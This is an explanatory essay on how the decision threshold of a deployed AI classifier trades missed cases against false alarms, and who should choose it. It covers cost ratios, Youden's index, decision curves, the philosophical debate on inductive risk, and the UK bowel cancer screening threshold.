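# Who should set the error tolerance of a deployed AI system

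## What an operating threshold is

Many AI systems that sort people first give each person a score. The score may be an estimated probability, such as a 12% chance of cancer, or just a number that ranks people by how likely they are to have whatever the system looks for. Someone has to choose the score at which the system acts, and that score is its operating threshold. Only people who score at or above it get the hospital referral, the alert or the loan refusal. Lenders call this threshold a cutoff.

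Estimating a probability and deciding whether to act on it are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the first to asking how likely rain is and the second to asking whether to take an umbrella. Two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about the umbrella. Unless someone chooses another threshold, scikit-learn acts on any probability above 0.5. According to the guide, this default suits few real uses. A doctor looking for tumours would want to act on a much lower probability, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra test. In the guide's insurance example, the tuned threshold is about 0.02.

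No threshold separates people perfectly, because some people without the condition score higher than some people who have it. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about airline screening and no-fly lists. The scores of dangerous and harmless passengers will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so whoever sets the threshold has to accept some errors of each kind.

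### The four outcomes

The ADNEX model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied the model to data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. With the threshold at 10%, the model flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had cancer (true positives) and 164 had a benign tumour (false positives). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 had cancer (false negatives, or misses).

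Most of the terms used to describe error rates are ratios of these counts. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system does flag, here the remaining 36% of women with benign tumours. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition, here 49%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

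Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right among people who have the condition and among people who don't, but nobody knows which group a patient is in when the score arrives. The patient and the doctor have only the flag at that point, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, while screening programmes usually look for far rarer conditions.

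### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a condition that 1% of them have, so 100 people have it and 9,900 do not. The system can run at a lower threshold (A) or a higher one (B).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| People with the condition found | 90 | 70 |
| People with the condition missed | 10 | 30 |
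| False positives | 990 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 1,080 | 268 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 26% |

Even at B, about three in four flagged people do not have the condition. There are 99 people without the condition for each person with it, so at a specificity of 98% the system still wrongly flags about two people for each person who has it.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not much help in choosing a threshold. It is 90% at A and 97.7% at B, and a system that flagged nobody would score 99%. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy is still popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist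 Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two that do not specialise in health.

It is more useful to compare only the people whose results differ between A and B. Moving from B to A finds 20 more people with the condition and adds 792 false positives, or 39.6 for each extra person found. A is therefore the better choice only if a false negative is at least 39.6 times as bad as a false positive. The number of false positives one is willing to accept to avoid one false negative is called the cost ratio.

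The break-even point depends on the population as much as on the model. If each threshold keeps the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, moving from B to A finds 200 more cases per 10,000 patients and adds 720 false positives, so the break-even ratio drops from 39.6 to 3.6. A threshold that seems to produce too many false positives in the general population may be sensible in the clinic.

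### The ROC curve

A system with a continuous score has many possible thresholds, and each gives its own pair of error rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. In the example, A has a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 90%, while B has a false positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 70%. Both points lie on the same curve because they come from the same model. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, where the system finds more people and raises more false alarms.

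A better model has a curve closer to the top left corner. Suppose a new model could reach A's sensitivity at B's specificity. It would find 90 people and produce 198 false positives, which is better than both old options however missed cases are weighed against false positives. Changing the old model's threshold can't achieve that. Somebody still has to choose a point on the new model's curve.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how much one real model's error rates can change with its threshold. They ran the model, ADNEX, on a different set of patients, 41% of whom had cancer.

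| ADNEX threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

The model is the same in every row of the table. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a risk model has no single sensitivity, and they complain that researchers often publish a sensitivity without the threshold that produced it. The 31% threshold minimises the total number of mistakes in these data, but it misses 12% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the lowest threshold in the table.

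People often sum up the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that ranks everyone correctly. That figure averages over thresholds nobody would use and can mislead when the curves of two models cross. The way people set the threshold can also change which of two models does better. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) compared two models on the same data and averaged their losses over the whole range of possible error costs. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the second model did better, with a loss of 0.375 against 0.510 for the first. When they kept the same models but let the share of cases flagged move with the costs, the first did better, with a loss of 0.188 against 0.248.

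### From costs to a threshold

If the score is a trustworthy probability, the cost ratio fixes the threshold directly. Trustworthy here means calibrated: among people to whom the model gives a 10% chance, about 10 in 100 do have the condition. Assume also that correct decisions cost nothing. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and take a person whose probability is p. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not act, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

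p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If a miss is β times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + β). A β of 9 gives a threshold of 10%. A β of 1 gives 50%, which is the software's default, so anyone who keeps the default is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

The formula makes the same comparison as the head count. Moving from B to A flags 812 more people, of whom 20, or about 2.5%, have the condition. With a cost ratio of 39.6, the formula also gives a threshold of about 2.5%. Those 812 people are worth flagging if their average risk is above the threshold that the cost ratio implies.

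Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) used the risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment to derive the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should test or treat. Elkan set out the rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and stressed that a cost can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

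Elkan's card-fraud example also shows why the right threshold can differ from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%. It should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance passes about 4%, even though most of the payments it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate.

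Thresholds can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to donated kidneys, which a model can either keep in the normal order of offers or route out of order. In the main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the model keeps a kidney in order only if the probability that this is correct is at least two thirds.

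Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Correct decisions often cause some harm, because treatment has risks even for people who need it. In their ADNEX illustration, Wynants and colleagues put the harm of a miss at 95, of a false positive at 5 and of a true positive at 15, where each number is a rough percentage of patients who die or are severely harmed. The benefit of catching a case is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Ignoring the harm to correctly treated patients would have given 5%.

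Poor calibration can do more damage. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted. A cost ratio of 9 implies a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the lowest total cost in those data was 6%. One would expect a lower threshold to work better when a model understates risk. The remedy is to use local data either to correct the probabilities or to choose a new threshold.

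### Three ways of setting the number

In practice people tend to start from a target sensitivity, from a cost ratio or from the capacity for follow-up.

A target sensitivity is the easiest to state. An organisation decides that the system must find, say, 90% of cases, and then uses the highest threshold that achieves it. But the target does not account for the false positives that result. Van Calster and colleagues object that "at least 90%" sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, and they see no decision-analytic basis for it. The screening example supports their objection. If A and B are the only options, a 90% target selects A in both settings, although the last 20 percentage points of sensitivity add 39.6 false positives per extra case found in the general population and 3.6 in the clinic.

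Starting from a cost ratio makes the trade-off explicit. One way to get a ratio is to ask clinicians how many unnecessary operations they would accept to treat one cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two. Such a wide range makes it hard to choose a single threshold, and more data on the model would not narrow it much, because the ratio is partly a judgement about what matters. Wynants and colleagues add that reliable figures on costs are rare and may not carry over from one health system to another. Where waiting lists are long, for instance, a false positive also delays someone who needs the appointment.

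The third method sets the threshold by capacity. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) treats capacity as the largest share of cases that a system may flag, given the scans, audits or inspections available to check them. If the screening programme in the example has 300 follow-up appointments, it can use B but not A, whatever the cost ratio. Only paying for more appointments would change that, so whoever sets the budget also chooses the threshold, perhaps without knowing it.

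A service can sometimes do more good by flagging more people than it has places for. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, imagine 100 people and a service with 20 places, handed out at random among those who ask. One person in ten asks unprompted, and six in ten ask if the system flags them. Flagging the top 20 people produces exactly 20 requests, but eight of those come from people whom the system did not flag. Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests, so the service must turn five down, but the expected number of people served who need the service rises from 14.0 to 14.2. The gain can be much larger. In the team's simulation, which used data from a hospital alert system, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold.

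In practice, organisations mix these methods. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and lets them choose a threshold based on both performance and workload. The figures include the number of alerts per true case, which in the screening example would be 12 at A and just under 4 at B. Tired ward staff may care about this number most.

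### Who bears the errors and who can change the number

Four parties have a stake in the threshold. The developer builds the system and often ships it with a threshold already set. The deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a police force, uses it on other people. The regulator is the public authority that sets conditions on the system's sale or use. The affected people are those the system makes decisions about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act places most of the legal duties for a high-risk system on the developer who puts it on the market (the "provider"). The provider must write instructions for use, and the deployer must follow them and monitor how the system performs.

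The two kinds of error at a deployed threshold can harm different people. In the screening example, a miss harms the person whose disease goes undetected. A false positive causes the flagged person worry and perhaps an invasive test, and it takes up one of the deployer's appointments. Before the test, people don't know which error, if any, they will face, so each has some reason to care about both. In airport screening, a false positive harms the wrongly flagged passenger, while a miss harms everyone else on the plane. People exposed to only one kind of error are likely to want a different threshold from people exposed to both.

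It also matters who can change the threshold. A developer may lock it or leave it adjustable. A deployer who can adjust it may still lack the local data to choose a better value, or the staff to handle the extra flags from a lower one. A regulator may approve one threshold, require a minimum sensitivity, or set no requirement. A patient can sometimes set a personal threshold, if the doctor shares the probability instead of a label and there is time to discuss it. People who learn only that the system flagged them, or who never learn that it did not flag them, can't dispute the threshold because they don't know what it is.

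## Why accuracy data cannot choose the threshold

Testing a system on more people gives a more precise estimate of its ROC curve, but it won't settle how many unnecessary biopsies are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. If that is right, the choice of threshold is partly a policy decision, and people who are good at measuring accuracy have no special authority to make it. Philosophers of science have argued about a more general version of this claim since the 1950s.

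### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make ethical judgements because their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, it should take much more evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Significance tests involve the same judgement, because the researcher has to choose a level such as 5% or 1%. Rudner quotes an admission in a statistics textbook that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

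Rudner argued that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough even if they only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. On his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) defended the reply to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough to justify injecting a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for both the doctor and the vet will therefore serve at least one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that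 scientists should give both of them the probability, without accepting even hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious, possibly fatal, difficulties, but he did not think they could rescue Rudner's.

Jeffrey's advice suits AI quite well, since many models already produce a probability. Much like Jeffrey's scientist, a developer who sells one cancer model to a screening programme and a specialist clinic can report the probability and let each customer choose a threshold. But somebody still has to decide whether a 12% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy, and whoever does so is judging, knowingly or not, how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. Rudner and Jeffrey agree that someone has to make this judgement, but disagree about whether it should be the scientist.

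*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* applies the same idea to chatbots. One problem in this 2026 paper describes a struggling student and specifies how serious it is to fail to help a student who needs it, but not how serious it is to intervene unnecessarily. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing information and make no decision.

The probability itself may not be free of value judgements. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that they enter much earlier, when scientists choose methods and classify data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the number of liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper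 industry, and got different counts each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. The 1990 review led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused other liver damage visible on the slides. A regulator who receives only the final risk estimate can't undo these choices, so Jeffrey's division of labour still leaves some value judgements with the scientists.

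AI developers face borderline cases too. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists rated X-rays for several diseases on a scale from 0 (no suspicion) to 4 (certain). To measure the AI's sensitivity, the researchers had to decide which ratings counted as disease. Their strictest standard counted only a 4, while the one used for their main results counted everything from 1 ("unlikely") upwards. A standard statistical rule gave lower thresholds for broader definitions of disease. A hospital that receives only the AI's scores would not know that anyone had chosen a definition.

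How a system presents its output can also force a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing partly from the form in which they have to report results. The same issue arises when an AI product shows a nurse a red or green light, because somebody has chosen where green turns to red. The nurse can't weigh the two kinds of error differently without seeing the score.

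### Rules that look neutral

Many developers choose a threshold by a statistical rule without mentioning the consequences of each kind of error. A popular rule is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the earlier screening example, the index is 0.80 at threshold A (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) and 0.68 at threshold B (70% and 98%), so a developer following this rule would choose A.

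To find the cost ratio behind this choice, write π for prevalence. The average cost of errors per person is

π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP.

Maximising Youden's index is the same as minimising (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity), which gives the two error rates equal weight. That minimises the cost only if π × C_FN equals (1 − π) × C_FP, or

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / π.

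At a prevalence of 1%, the rule therefore treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false positive, and at 10%, as 9 times as bad. This ratio depends only on how common the disease is, not on how much harm each error does. But a missed cancer does not become one-eleventh as serious, relative to an unnecessary biopsy, because the patient is in a specialist clinic, where prevalence is higher, instead of a screening programme.

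The resulting ratio can also be too low. In the ovarian tumour data where 41% of patients had cancer, Youden's index weights a missed cancer only 1.4 times as heavily as a false positive. The clinicians Van Calster and colleagues consulted gave thresholds that imply ratios from 1.5 to 19, so the supposedly neutral rule gives a ratio just below their range.

Youden's index is attractive partly because a developer can calculate it on a test set with an artificially high share of sick patients, without knowing where customers will use the system. But without that knowledge, the developer can't know what cost ratio the threshold will imply once the system is in use.

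Choosing the most accurate threshold treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, as does using the default threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Their other example is prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction whether or not the man has cancer. Catching a cancer prevents a death but causes that side effect, while a false positive only causes the side effect. The two errors are therefore equally bad only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

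In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) regard the 0.5 threshold as a convention with no clear principle behind it, except where the two errors are equally harmful and the model is correct. They are also puzzled by a US guideline that recommends preventive treatment to women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. That threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is about 58 times as harmful as treating one who wouldn't. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for the threshold in the documentation, and they think it odd that it doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, which can change how much a mistake matters.

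### One per cent for one per cent

Rudolph and colleagues wanted a rule that accounted for the patients a hospital sees. They estimated the AI's sensitivity from 563 X-rays selected to include many showing disease, and ran the AI on 15,786 routine X-rays from a university hospital to see how many it would flag at each threshold. Their rule is to lower the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays flagged. They chose the rule by what they call internal expert consensus.

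The rule gives equal weight to one percentage point of sensitivity and one of alerts, but sensitivity is a share of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung, while alerts are a share of all X-rays. Of 10,000 outpatient X-rays, an estimated 2.5%, or 250, show a collapsed lung. One more point of sensitivity finds 2.5 more of these cases, and one more point of alerts flags 100 more X-rays. At the stopping point, the rule therefore allows 97.5 false positives for 2.5 extra cases, or 39 for each. In general the ratio is (1 − π) / π, as for Youden's index, provided that sensitivity in the hospital matches sensitivity in the test set. The table applies this formula to the study's estimates of prevalence.

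| Finding | Outpatient prevalence | Implied cost ratio | Inpatient prevalence | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2.5% | 39 | 12.5% | 7 |
| Nodules | 8.0% | 11.5 | 5.5% | 17.2 |
| Suspected pneumonia | 23.5% | 3.3 | 29.0% | 2.4 |
| Fluid around the lung | 23.5% | 3.3 | 46.5% | 1.2 |

It is hard to see why missing a collapsed lung should be 39 times as bad as a false positive in an outpatient but only 7 times as bad in someone already ill enough to be in hospital.

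Rudolph and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that, beyond the stopping point, the AI no longer usefully distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. At that point, the next patients in line for a flag do have the condition about as often as patients in general, so the AI does no better than picking people at random. But those patients may still be worth flagging. Nearly half the inpatients had fluid around the lung. For that finding, the rule would stop when almost half of the next patients had it, and most doctors would probably want to hear about them.

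The team presents the result as an upper limit on how sensitive the AI should be, not as the setting every hospital should use. For fluid around the lung in outpatients, the limit raises sensitivity from 46.8% at the developer's default to 87.2%, and the share of X-rays flagged from 10.6% to 44.0%. A hospital could reasonably choose a setting between the default and the limit. But setting an upper limit also requires a judgment about how much worse a missed finding is than a false positive, and anyone who thinks a missed collapsed lung is 100 times as bad has a reason to exceed the team's limit.

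### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, puts the cost ratio in plain view. It scores a model by its net benefit:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people tested, and t is the probability at which someone thinks action becomes worthwhile. The fraction t / (1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a cost ratio of 9, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive.

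The table gives the net benefit of thresholds A and B, and of flagging everyone, in the screening example with 1% prevalence. The figures are per 10,000 people, so a net benefit of 80 is as good as finding 80 cases with no false positives. Flagging nobody always scores 0.

| Cost ratio | t | Threshold A | Threshold B | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 80 | 68 | 0 |
| 39.6 | 2.5% | 65 | 65 | −150 |
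| 9 | 10% | −20 | 48 | −1,000 |

The error rates are the same in every row, but the best choice changes. At a ratio of 9, A is worse than having no system. In the top row, t equals the prevalence, so net benefit is Youden's index multiplied by the prevalence, which is why 0.80 and 0.68 reappear as 80 and 68. Maximising Youden's index therefore means using only that row, whatever anyone thinks about the harms.

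A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, and the model's threshold changes with t. If one model has the higher curve across the whole range that people find plausible, they can choose that model without agreeing on a cost ratio, but they still need a ratio to set its threshold.

Flores and colleagues want to summarise performance over such a range in one number. They start with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). It equals the average loss from errors over every threshold from 0 to 1, and critics object that this includes thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend averaging only over a plausible range, using either the Brier score or a similar measure called log loss. The range should start where the harms of acting no longer outweigh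 any realistic benefit, and end where no patient would demand more certainty before acting.

Different sources recommend preventive treatment for breast cancer above a predicted risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Researchers trained one model to predict this risk in the normal way and adapted another to work well around 2%. Over all thresholds, the adapted model did worse, with a log loss of 0.193 against 0.155 (lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, it did better, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. A developer who used the overall score would therefore have picked the model that does worse in the range where treatment is decided.

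Choosing the range is still a value judgement, though an easier one than choosing a single number. People who disagree over whether to choose 2% or 3% may well agree that 20% is too high. The method also assumes that the scores are probabilities. Where a service can act on only a fixed number of people, Flores and colleagues instead recommend measuring how well the model ranks people.

### When the stakes are uncertain

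Dominitz and Manski consider a doctor who can either monitor a patient or treat aggressively. On their scale, welfare under monitoring is 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one. Aggressive treatment removes the disease but has side effects, so every treated patient has the same welfare, U, between 0 and 1. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 1 − U. If U is 0.9, the threshold is 10%.

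When the model is correct, the mathematics supports Jeffrey. A researcher can supply probabilities without knowing U, and a doctor can choose the threshold later, without making the result any worse. When the model is systematically wrong, the usual threshold may no longer be best, and choosing the model and threshold together sometimes gives better results. Real models are usually wrong to some extent, so a developer who supplies only a probability may leave the deployer without information that matters for the threshold.

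The doctor may not know U either. Dominitz and Manski compare decision rules by their regret, which is the welfare lost compared with the best decision someone could make knowing the true risk and the true U. They look for the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a patient's risk is 8% and U could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, so the right threshold is between 5% and 15%. Treating the patient could lose up to 0.07 (if the right threshold is 15%), while monitoring could lose up to 0.03 (if it is 5%), so the doctor should monitor. If the risk is 12%, the two losses swap and the doctor should treat.

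Minimising the largest regret over a range for U is a sensible way to act without pretending to know the stakes exactly. It still requires a value judgement, because somebody has to supply the range and decide to minimise the largest regret. Jeffrey had similar doubts about an older rule that minimises the largest possible loss. He thought it was sometimes appropriate but too cautious for general use, and complained that nobody had explained when to use it.

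Differences between people can matter even more than uncertainty. In one of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, treatment gives four groups of patients welfare of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. With a correct model, the largest regret is zero if each group has its own threshold, but 0.28 if the best single threshold is used for everyone. A doctor with no risk predictions, who chose a treatment for each group from these welfare values alone, could keep the largest regret to 0.20, which is lower than with the correct model and a single threshold.

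### What is left for the technical experts

Technical work still matters. Experts have to check the model's calibration, measure the error rates at each threshold among the people the system will assess, and find out how common the condition is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who connect the philosophical debate to signal detection theory, stress that nobody can place a threshold sensibly without knowing how common the condition is. Better models and larger studies leave less to argue about, but they can be expensive. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats.

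Experts can also show people the options. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, the study of donated kidneys, reports results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from about 91% down to 10%. A transplant surgeon who disagrees with the ratio used for the main results can look up the results for another.

Experts can gather evidence about the cost ratio. Hospitals can count biopsy complications and the hours staff spend on false positives, and health economists survey people about how they value different states of health. Such measurements can greatly narrow the range of reasonable thresholds, and setting a threshold without looking at them is little better than guessing.

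Somebody has to decide whose costs to measure. In Elkan's card-fraud example, the $20 cost of refusing a legitimate payment falls on the bank. A customer who can't pay for a hotel room late at night would give a different figure, which will never appear in the bank's accounts. Dominitz and Manski say that they assess welfare from the clinician's perspective, which matches the patients' only under further assumptions. A false positive about dioxin can burden industry with unnecessary rules, and a false negative can harm public health. Even with exact dollar figures for both, a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give industry and the public.

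Setting the threshold by averaging how bad people consider each kind of error is also a policy choice. Flores and colleagues note that men with prostate cancer may agree that survival comes first and still disagree about how bad it is to live with the side effects of treatment. A threshold based on their average answer would be too low for some of them and too high for others. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

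Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that thresholds based on social values are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as thresholds based on evidence alone. They may be right that values don't single out one correct number. But they are discussing the standard for accepting scientific claims, and a scientist can often wait for more evidence before accepting one. A hospital using an alert system can't wait in the same way, because the system either flags each patient or doesn't, at whatever threshold is set. If several thresholds are defensible, accuracy figures don't give the developer a better claim to choose among them than the hospital or its patients have.

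## The blood threshold in UK bowel cancer screening

Bowel cancer screening in the UK involves the same kind of choice as setting an AI system's error tolerance, although it does not rely on AI to decide whom to refer. A laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and public bodies decide how much blood justifies further tests. They publish this threshold along with estimates of the effects of other thresholds.

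### How the test works

UK bowel cancer screening uses the faecal immunochemical test (FIT). As the UK National Screening Committee explains in *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the programme in England posts a kit every two years to people aged 50 to 74, who send back a small sample. The laboratory measures haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red, in micrograms per gram of faeces (µg/g). Bowel cancers often bleed, but so do haemorrhoids and some polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. If the reading is above the threshold, the programme invites the person for more tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the large bowel with a camera and can remove any polyps. A colonoscopy occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel wall.

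England's threshold has been 120 µg/g. In January 2026, NHS England announced in *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* that it would lower the threshold to 80 across the country by March 2028. Scotland has used 80 since it introduced FIT in 2017, and Wales has already lowered its threshold to 80. Northern Ireland still used 120 in April 2026, according to Bowel Cancer UK's *Northern Ireland at a standstill as delays to lowering bowel cancer screening* (2026).

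The same test has a much lower threshold outside screening. Official guidance tells family doctors to refer patients with symptoms of bowel cancer if their reading is at least 10. A reading of 50 therefore leads to urgent tests for a patient with symptoms, but not for a screening participant anywhere in the UK. The lower threshold makes sense because cancer is more common among people with symptoms.

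### How the committee arrived at 20

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four nations. According to Bowel Cancer UK (2026), it reviews whether screening is safe, effective and a good use of NHS resources. One of its standing criteria is that the distribution of test values in the population should be known and a suitable cutoff agreed.

The committee approved FIT in 2015 and then had to choose the age range and the threshold. *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), a briefing for committee members, describes the process. The University of Sheffield built a model of the disease and its costs. Committee members and screening experts examined the model at two special meetings, and the modellers revised it considerably. The committee then held a three-month public consultation on two options. One combined a less sensitive FIT with a single camera examination of the lower bowel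 at about 60. The other used FIT alone from 50 to 74, at a threshold below 93.

Thirty-six responses came in. Most respondents who stated a preference favoured FIT alone, often with reservations. Some questioned whether the committee should base policy on a model at all, or whether cost-effectiveness should decide the matter. Others worried about finding and training enough staff. The Sheffield team had concluded that setting the threshold as low as possible, down to 20, was most cost-effective.

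Twelve members attended the decisive meeting, including three patient and public representatives. The committee's law professor and its ethicist sent apologies. According to the *Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018* (2018), the committee recommended an "adjustable threshold", with the aim of reaching 20 "when capacity allows". Scotland was already monitoring its services so that it could match the threshold to the number of colonoscopies they could manage.

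The Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, and the public health minister, Steve Brine, accepted the recommendations for England that August. Public Health England's press release, *Bowel screening to start at 50* (2018), was about the lower starting age and did not mention a threshold. The number appeared only in the minutes, which came out the same day.

The committee compares options partly by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. In *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, Whyte and Sun (2025) explain why the number of cancers found is a poor substitute for QALYs. The count doesn't show how early doctors found the cancers, how old the patients were, or whether the cancers would ever have caused harm. QALYs also account for cancers prevented and injuries from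 colonoscopy.

The committee also uses net monetary benefit, which puts a price on each QALY and subtracts the costs. Whyte and Sun estimate that a threshold of 80 would eventually gain 3,135 more QALYs a year than a threshold of 120 and save £32 million in cancer treatment. If a QALY is worth £20,000, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the extra screening and follow-up cost less than about £95 million a year. NHS England's announcement includes the £32 million saving but not the cost of the extra colonoscopies.

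Here, the price put on a QALY and the weights given to different states of health determine how bad each kind of error is judged to be. Adding up QALYs also lets one person's longer life outweigh another person's torn bowel. The consultation gave people a chance to object to that trade-off, and some objected to deciding by cost-effectiveness.

### What each threshold would do

Whyte and Sun prepared their 2025 estimates for the Department of Health and Social Care, which wanted to know what England could manage. The table shows their annual figures for England, except for the last column, which is calculated from those figures.

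| Threshold (µg/g) | Positive tests | People attending follow-up | Cancers found | Bowel perforations | Fewer deaths a year in the long run | Extra follow-ups per extra cancer, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 78,522 | 6,292 | 86 | – | – |
| 100 | 118,093 | 90,422 | 6,624 | 99 | 388 | 36 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 117 | 867 | 50 |
| 60 | 172,250 | 131,888 | 7,286 | 144 | 1,486 | 76 |
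| 40 | 232,652 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 195 | 2,343 | 13 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 329 | 3,706 | 93 |

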